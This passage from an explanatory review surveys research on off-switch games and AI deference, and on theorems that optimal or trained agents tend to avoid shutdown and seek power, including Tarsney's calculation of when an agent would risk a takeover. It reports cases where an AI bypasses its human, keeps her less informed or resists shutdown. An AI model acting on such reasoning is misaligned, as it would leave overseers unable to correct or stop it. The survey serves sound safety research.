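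Communication helps if the AI can say enough. In the File Deletion Game, if the AI can tell the human which type of code it has, it can always defer and the payoff rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI send more messages can make it defer less if it still can't report everything it sees.

Garber and colleagues find the same surprising effects when the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask her. In the first game, for example, she could infer that the code is modern. In the File Deletion Game, she would make the same choices without such an inference. When the human ignores these clues, giving her more information can even lower the payoff, which may give the AI a reason to keep her less informed.

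In each example, the AI bypasses the human because doing so serves her interests, as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, in which case maximizing it may be the wrong aim. They also leave open how often such situations occur in practice. Still, the examples refute the claim that an AI with the right goals will always defer to a rational person. They do so in the case that matters most for advanced AI, where the system knows things its supervisor does not.

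### Learning from what people choose

In the original game, the robot starts with beliefs about U, whereas in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) it has to learn them. The human first sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options, which it uses to estimate how much she values each option. The robot may then propose a replacement for her current option. It can make the change, leave things as they are, or let her decide. Her judgement of each option includes random noise, so she is most likely to choose wrongly between options of similar value.

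| | Robot is certain of her values | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Human is rational** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Human makes errors** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

A robot with no uncertainty is indifferent between deferring to a rational human and not deferring. If the human can make errors, the robot needs some uncertainty before it will defer, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. If sending a message lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

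Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's values never deferred. They conclude that designers should not rely on models such as neural networks that give only point predictions. Designers can also build neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, and the objection does not apply to those.

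People can also seem irrational when they have to choose between two options and can't say that the two are hard to compare. Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat that scores 8 for space and 2 for location and another that scores 3 and 7. The first flat scores higher, 5.3 to 4.8, if she gives space 55 percent of the weight, but the second scores higher, 5.2 to 4.7, if she gives it 45 percent. Forced to choose on different days, she may reverse her choice without having made a mistake. A robot that assumes her weights are fixed will treat the reversal as an error, and if it is certain of her values, it will stop deferring to her.

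Benavoli and colleagues let her answer that she can't compare the flats, and they have the robot learn a separate scale for each thing she cares about. If she is rational, no other action is then better on every scale than deferring. This restores only part of the original result. There may also be no action that is better on every scale than acting without her, so the robot may have no reason to prefer deferring.

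### Several AI systems with different goals

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumptions about the human and about shared payoffs together. Its model has no off switch. A user has to choose an action and can first consult several AI systems, which know things she doesn't and want to influence her choice. None of them needs to share her goals, but some weighted average of their goals must match hers to within ε, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

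For example, a doctor might consult several medical AI systems whose objectives all include patients' recovery, but each also favours its maker's drugs. If every relevant company has a system, these biases can cancel out when averaged. If one system withholds useful information, a rival may provide it. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium a rational user loses at most 2ε compared with consulting a single, perfectly aligned system, provided that such a system could teach her which action is best.

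A later version of the model replaces the rational user with one who reports her beliefs honestly and picks better actions more often, but not always. The parameter λ measures how reliably she picks the best action. Her imperfect choices add a loss of at most ln(n)/λ, where n is the number of actions. With ten actions and a λ of 50, that is about 0.05. This version drops the assumption that an aligned system could teach her exactly which action is best, but it does assume that her information and the AI systems' information overlap, so that each is less useful once she has the other.

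The guarantee also includes a loss from errors in the user's estimates, and this loss shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With the same numbers and perfectly matching goals, keeping the total guaranteed loss below 0.2 would take about 10²⁹ rounds. This is an upper bound, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but at realistic lengths the theorem guarantees this user almost nothing. A third version avoids the problem by having the user test all the systems and then consult only the best one. This restores the 2ε bound without any condition on what she could learn, but again requires her to be rational.

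Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of imperfect AI systems can match a person's values better than any one system. They had a language model rate films under 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted average matched human ratings with about 70 to 75 percent less squared error than the best single prompt. This supports the assumption when the differences between systems are partly accidental, but it is weaker evidence about companies with conflicting interests, some of which may be common to the whole industry.

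### How uncertainty supports deference

*The Veto Variable* (2026) states two conditions for the off-switch result. The robot's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, and the robot must regard the human's interventions as a sufficiently rational guide to that objective. The robot has less reason to defer if either condition weakens. Garber and colleagues' examples show that even a perfectly rational human must also know enough, because the robot gains nothing by asking her about something she is equally unsure of.

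Designers therefore can't guarantee deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Suppose a robot's actions are good 90 percent of the time, but its designers make it believe the figure is 60 percent. It will defer to a human who is wrong 30 percent of the time, earning an average of 6 when acting alone would have earned 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that such losses grow when the robot has more actions to choose from. Because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use, they advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately.

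If the robot's uncertainty is accurate, its deference depends on how its judgement compares with the human's. As AI systems get better at predicting what people want, they will have less reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying her orders. This result is reassuring if the model is good, but an off switch is most useful when the model is wrong and nobody has noticed.

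Some researchers therefore look for ways to make AI systems accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between courses of events of different lengths, and so have no reason to resist shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking obedience to a shutdown command above every other goal, so that no amount of success at a task could justify ignoring it. They argue that designers should build this priority in, because a system would have trouble learning it from examples of human choices. A robot with this rule obeys no matter how confident it is or how often the human errs. The car in the preschool example would also obey a shutdown command from the toddler, so its designers would have to decide whose commands count.

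## Optimal behaviour: theorems about seeking power

AI systems need special rules for accepting shutdown only if they would otherwise have a reason to resist it. In the off-switch game, whether the robot has such a reason depends on what it believes about the human. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; published version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues considered all the reward functions an agent might have. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most of these functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because an agent that keeps running has more options.

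### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to one room and the second to a choice of three rooms. The agent stays forever in the room it enters, and each room gives a fixed reward at every step. If the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to distribute them among the four rooms. The 10 is behind the first door in 6 of these arrangements and behind the second in 18. An agent that always gets the highest reward therefore takes the second door in three quarters of these arrangements. The result is the same for any four different rewards.

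If the room behind the first door stands for shutdown, three quarters of the arrangements favour staying on. With 999 rooms behind the second door, the share would be 99.9 percent.

Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say the second door is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the first door. In the proof, whenever the first door is best, swapping the reward in its room with the reward in one particular room behind the second door makes the second door best. This swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so the arrangements that favour the first door cannot outnumber those that favour the second. The swap works because the options behind the second door include a copy of the option behind the first, which is the symmetry the theorem requires.

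The condition is easier to meet if the agent maximises only its average reward over unlimited time, since then only where it ends up matters. Such an agent will tend to avoid shutdown, which designers often model as a state the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

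The paper measures the power of a position by how much reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward in each room is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a single room is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4, so the second door gives the agent more power.

But more power is not always better for most reward functions. In another of the paper's examples, one route leads to three final states and a second route leads to only two of them. The first route gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the best state is the one that only it reaches. This problem does not arise at a fork whose branches never meet again, such as the two doors.

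### Rules that follow the rewards

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. The result for the two doors does not need optimality, however. Suppose an agent enters the room with the highest reward 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. If the 10 is behind the first door, the agent takes the second door 30 percent of the time. If the 10 is behind the second door, it takes that door 90 percent of the time. Averaged over all 24 arrangements, this comes to

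¼ × 0.3 + ¾ × 0.9 = 0.75,

the same as for a perfect agent. An agent that always chose the lowest reward would also take the second door three quarters of the time.

The average is the same for any rule that depends only on the rewards, not on which rooms they are in. Such a rule gives each reward some chance of being chosen, and each reward is behind the first door in a quarter of the arrangements. On average, the first door is therefore chosen a quarter of the time.

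Other rules give different results. One agent might always take the first door, whatever the rewards. Another might toss a coin to choose a door, then enter the best room behind it, so it takes the second door half the time. This second agent uses rewards to choose a room, but they don't affect its choice of door.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) turned this idea into a theorem that does not assume optimality. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, rearranging its rewards would make it favour the second. The paper also addressed how strongly the larger set is favoured, which the earlier paper had left open. The pairing argument guarantees only that the second door does at least as well as the first. If the larger set of options contains n separate copies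 of the smaller one, at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For the two doors n is 3, which gives the full three quarters.

The theorem covers several kinds of imperfect agent, including a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. These outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and anything worth at least 3 is good enough. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so it survives half the time. It is never more likely to die than to survive, and averaged over all six orders it survives two thirds of the time.

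An agent that ignores the rewards and picks a room at random will also take the second door three quarters of the time. Turner and Tadepalli count this rule as trivially retargetable. The three-quarters figure is just the share of rooms behind the second door, so it is no sign of intelligence or a desire for power. Unlike this agent, a capable one can reach the highest reward wherever it is, including in places that are hard to get to.

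### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects items such as keys and swords. They reason about what different agents would do in the game, but did not run an experiment.

Whether the agent tends to stay alive depends on what the rewards are attached to. At the start of the game, the player has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, it will die in four fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards. If the rewards are attached to the situations it could end up in, it will usually climb down, because a living player can reach far more of them than a dead one.

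Whether changing the items' values redirects an agent also depends on how well it can explore. DQN, an early algorithm for training neural networks to play Atari games, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, whatever the items are worth. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the agent it trains stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values will make it go and get the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, should be even easier to redirect.

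Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can train an agent for many tasks. If they are right, a weak agent that does not resist shutdown offers little reassurance, because it may be unable to learn how.

### What reward does in training

Even a retargetable training method might not produce agents that pursue the reward, and Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it generally won't. In many training methods, reward only changes the network so that the behaviour leading to it becomes more likely. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes,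 but it has never learned to act for the sake of the button, so it has no particular reason to seize it.

Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs' conditions do not hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. AIXI would maximize reward by definition, but Turner knows of no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. Turner concludes that any reasoning that assumes agents optimize reward is "now suspect until otherwise supported".

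This is a serious problem for applying the 2021 theorem directly to trained agents. But Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. A system that searches possible plans for the one with the highest reward is closer to the agents in the theorem.

The essay also leaves much of the case for power-seeking intact, because an agent can have a reason to seek power without caring about reward. It argues that a robot that cares about tidying up will avoid pressing the button if pressing it would make the robot care about something else, since less rubbish would then end up in the bin. Turner says that most other goals would give an agent the same reason. This is an argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. In a footnote, Quintin Pope adds that such a robot would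 probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values against its wishes.

### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from Turner's criticism. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, but not necessarily the one the designers rewarded. The only requirement is that everything the agent does in its training situations is optimal for that goal.

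Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training also does not determine how much the agent values situations it has never encountered. Rearranging those values produces other goals that fit the training equally well, so the argument about the two doors applies again. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on would let it reach n states that it could revisit indefinitely. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, under their assumptions, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour carrying on. With nine such states, this is 90 percent.

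A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, so visiting the other state repeatedly has to be worth more than one immediate visit. For example, an agent might need ten steps to reach a room where it can then stay. If it values each reward 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier, going to the room is worth about 3.9 immediate visits, so the room counts. If the factor is 0.5, going there is worth only 0.004 immediate visits, so the room doesn't count.

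Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, and their result can reverse without this assumption. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and −0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent that doesn't shut down runs forever. Continuing then gives a discounted total of at most −5, while shutting down gives a single reward of at least −1, so shutting down is optimal for every goal. Turner and colleagues' model does not have this weakness, because their shutdown state gives its reward at every step, and subtracting the same amount from all rewards therefore does not change the agent's choice.

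Another assumption is that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any situation it met in training. The most important assumption is that training picks the goal at random, with every goal consistent with training equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. Their result no longer requires the agent to pursue the reward it was trained on, but it does require the agent to pursue its learned goal optimally.

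### Counting goals and predicting them

Nobody knows whether training makes every arrangement equally likely. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In the two-door example, suppose each of the 6 arrangements favouring the first door is nine times as likely as each of the 18 favouring the second. The agent will then take the first door three quarters of the time. The theorem is still true, because it counts the arrangements without weighting them by likelihood.

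Thorstad gives a reason to expect trained systems to depart from an even count of possible goals. A common worry is that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this goal and asked whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer is weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would act, but it suggests that a system trained on human writing can fill in values that its instructions leave out, which an even count doesn't account for.

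Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems, and the 2026 paper concentrates on three. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as wanting to disempower humanity. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent might likewise value power but not think it worth causing a catastrophe. Power in the theorems also means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

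The second challenge is an environment that Thorstad calls Dreamland. In it, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If they put nine such states behind the first door in the two-door example, that door would lead to nine of the twelve final states, so three quarters of all arrangements would favour it.

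If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers can solve the problem by offering agents a big enough Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all nine states about equally, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then counting all arrangements equally is wrong, and it might be wrong for the original shutdown state too. Either way, the proportion depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

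This is a strong objection to using the proportion as a forecast, but it is less effective against the simpler argument in *The Veto Variable* that an agent cannot do its job while it is off. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, shutting it down early makes success less likely. This argument does not depend on counting possible goals, and it still applies in the Dreamland case, because a delivery robot could not deliver anything from there either. But it shows only that the robot has some reason to avoid shutdown, not how strong that reason is compared with its others. The paper also reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who studied agents with randomly selected desires, found a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but no reason to think such an agent is more likely than not to act to promote its own survival.

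Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The theorems might still matter if an agent that accepts shutdown does so only by luck, so that slightly different training would have given it other values. Most rearrangements of its values would make it resist shutdown. But swapping the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to some unrelated state may not be a slight change. If designers have rewarded a robot thousands of times for stopping on command, small variations in its training will probably leave its preference for stopping in place.

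Experiments could help settle this. If one language model resisted shutdown in a test, that would show that such behaviour is possible, but the theorems are about proportions. To test them, researchers would have to train many systems with different rewards and record how often they keep their options open in new situations. *The Veto Variable* regards it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as something to avoid.

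### Absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of instrumental convergence, in which the agent need not maximize a sum of rewards. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and has a utility for each final outcome. Tarsney assumes that it maximizes expected utility, and represents ignorance of its goals by treating every rearrangement of its utilities as equally likely.

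In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. Under a stricter definition, the more powerful position must extend the agent's range in every direction, as extra money might by helping with whatever the agent wants. Almost every agent then strictly prefers that position and would accept at least a small risk to get it. With some simplification, these results apply to survival, because a surviving agent can always do nothing, and to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

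In real choices, gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

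| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| **Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers A, because it wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers B. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent it is cannot use any definition of power to predict which position it will choose.

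This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected-utility maximizer wants, no position is better for it than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and its current prospects are worth 0.4. It would attempt a takeover even if it had almost a 60 percent chance of failing and getting the worst outcome. If its current prospects were worth 0.95, it would not accept a risk above 5 percent.

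Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting agents capable enough to gain near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for such power and pursuing even a little is risky. Gaining power also does not always reduce other people's power. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

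The argument still treats the agent's goals as if they were drawn at random, and Tarsney does not claim that real systems will get their goals that way. Such systems might reliably have values that make them uninterested in power or harmless with it. But Tarsney also points out that concern does not require precise odds, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to justify it.
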